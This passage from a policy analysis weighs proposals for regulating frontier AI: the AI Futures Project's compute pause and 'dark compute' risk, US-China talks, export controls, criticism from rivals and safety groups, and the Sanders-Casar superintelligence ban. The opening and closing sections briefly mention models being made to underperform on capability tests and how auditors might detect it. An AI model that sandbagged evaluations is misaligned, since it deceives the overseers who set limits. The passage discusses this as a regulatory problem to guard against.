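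Each rule has loopholes. If companies have to devote 70% of their computing power to outside customers, a customer could use a model to generate training data and sell it back. The project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. Before a complete pause, a company could stockpile such data, and its staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A rule based on capability scores gives developers a reason to make a model underperform. The project expects auditors to catch this by training a copy of the model on the tested tasks and looking for signs that someone had trained it to underperform.

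To check compliance with a waiting period, an inspector would need a different kind of evidence, such as logs of which model did which research. The inspector would also have to decide what counts as research. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to speed up software that the company uses both to serve customers and to train models. The log would show the request, but the inspector would still have to judge whether it was allowed. In the project's view, auditors could work out such distinctions with practice.

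The line between permitted and prohibited work is hardest to police when a rule exempts safety research. Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt from its 14-day wait, and a regulator making that decision would know less about each project than the researchers do. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid having to judge which work qualifies by having companies publish the code and results of exempt work. A company that used its safety allowance to make models more capable would pay for all the computation while its competitors shared the benefit.

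If researchers have to publish everything, they may avoid testing the company's real models and methods, which would make their safety work less useful. The project would therefore start with 5% of computing power, a tolerable share even if all of it went to capabilities, and let auditors approve redactions case by case. Any useful discoveries that get published would also be available to foreign developers, so this remedy suits an international agreement better than one country acting alone.

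### An agreement with China

Reuters reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the most advanced systems, with another exchange due by November. Amodei applauded the incident channel. One government could learn through it about an accident in the other country, but the channel does not require anyone to stop training.

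For now, export controls have more effect on the pace of Chinese development. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to end remote access from China to data centres elsewhere. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names three bills he supports for this purpose: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. Lawmakers were negotiating to add them to defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. The proposals include closer tracking of Nvidia AI chips sold abroad.

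Export controls and international agreements can work against each other. Controls protect the American lead, which makes it easier for American companies to slow down, but they also give China less reason to accept limits on chips that the United States is already trying to deny it. Chip tracking could help with both, since inspectors under a future agreement would also need to know where the chips are.

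A compute-based pause would limit what the world's AI chips may do. In the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement, engineers would modify data centres to run finished models but not train new ones. People could keep using AI while development stopped. If the two governments had not prepared, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could quickly verify how the other was using its chips.

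The main danger is chips outside the agreement, which the project calls "dark compute". If half of the world's chips could finish a training run in 100 days, a hidden 5% would need 1,000 days. Better algorithms would shorten that time, so an agreement that tolerated some hidden chips would become less secure each year. A long pause also leaves idle chips that could allow a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep either side from gaining by a collapse. This threat requires governments to trust each other's warnings, because otherwise a false alarm could destroy the agreement the threat was meant to protect.

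The project estimates that if the United States slowed down alone, it could gain at most a year or so before China caught up, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. The estimate for an agreement is less certain, because no country has yet let foreigners inspect its AI data centres.

### Incumbents and entrants

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces his criticism. The concern is reasonable for fixed costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million but only about 0.03% for Anthropic.

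A law can avoid most of this by covering only the largest developers. Anthropic's June framework, for example, has thresholds for computing power and revenue. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also not apply to a newcomer that is still catching up. It would apply once the newcomer tried to overtake the leaders, but the leaders would face the same wait.

Incumbents can also shape a law by weakening it. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's essay but points out that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, the October draft, which would also have overridden some state AI laws. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, and he suggests testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company backs it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities.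 His proposal would let states set stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with federal law.

### Officials with a switch

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. The June order is a good reason to take this objection seriously. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to rival models with comparable cyber abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. However, Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI in the same month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

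The June order also supports the opposite conclusion. Officials used this power without any new law, through a secret letter that set no standard for restoring the models. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should give it meaningful standards and a defined process. Shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for a power to block models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A statute could require published reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court.

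The AI Futures Project admits that its risk cap is vulnerable to malicious officials, because nobody can easily prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company, and corruption is easier to detect when the rule is a number. People who distrust the regulator may reasonably prefer such a limit, even though it treats dangerous and harmless models alike.

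### Slower than China

President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that if the United States slowed down, China might too, because it also wants AI to be safe, and that if China did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. Poor security also weakens the case for racing. If Chinese spies can steal a model soon after American engineers finish it, the United States gains very little by going faster and could end up further ahead by going slower with better security.

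The plan to speed up again is the weakest part of this reply. It would mean racing when models are most dangerous, with a smaller lead than before. It would also depend on knowing how close China was, and Chinese companies could keep their best models secret. A domestic checkpoint rule is therefore easiest to defend when its stops are short compared with the lead, or when the government uses the time to improve security and negotiate.

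### Too weak to matter

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to case-by-case approval itself, because scientists don't know how to reliably predict what a model might do. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Common Dreams reports both criticisms. thezvi supports compulsory tests and audits but doubts that either would have much effect, since the leading developers already test their models and use outside testers.

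*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. In the payoff table, these penalties are large enough to deter cheating even if inspectors catch only a small share of it.

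Amodei argues that a halt is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would separate the objection about China from the belief that AI is worth building soon. Sanders and Casar propose international agreements and export controls to deal with other countries, which would need much the same inspection as a compute-based pause.

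A ban also has to define which systems it covers. The bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Taken literally, that definition might already cover some models on sale in 2026. A narrower one would give officials the same problem they would have at a checkpoint, because they would have to test each model to find out whether it met the definition, and a model might score below its real ability. The bill also includes checkpoints after the pause, when the new agency would review models below the limit and monitor frontier systems at every stage of development.
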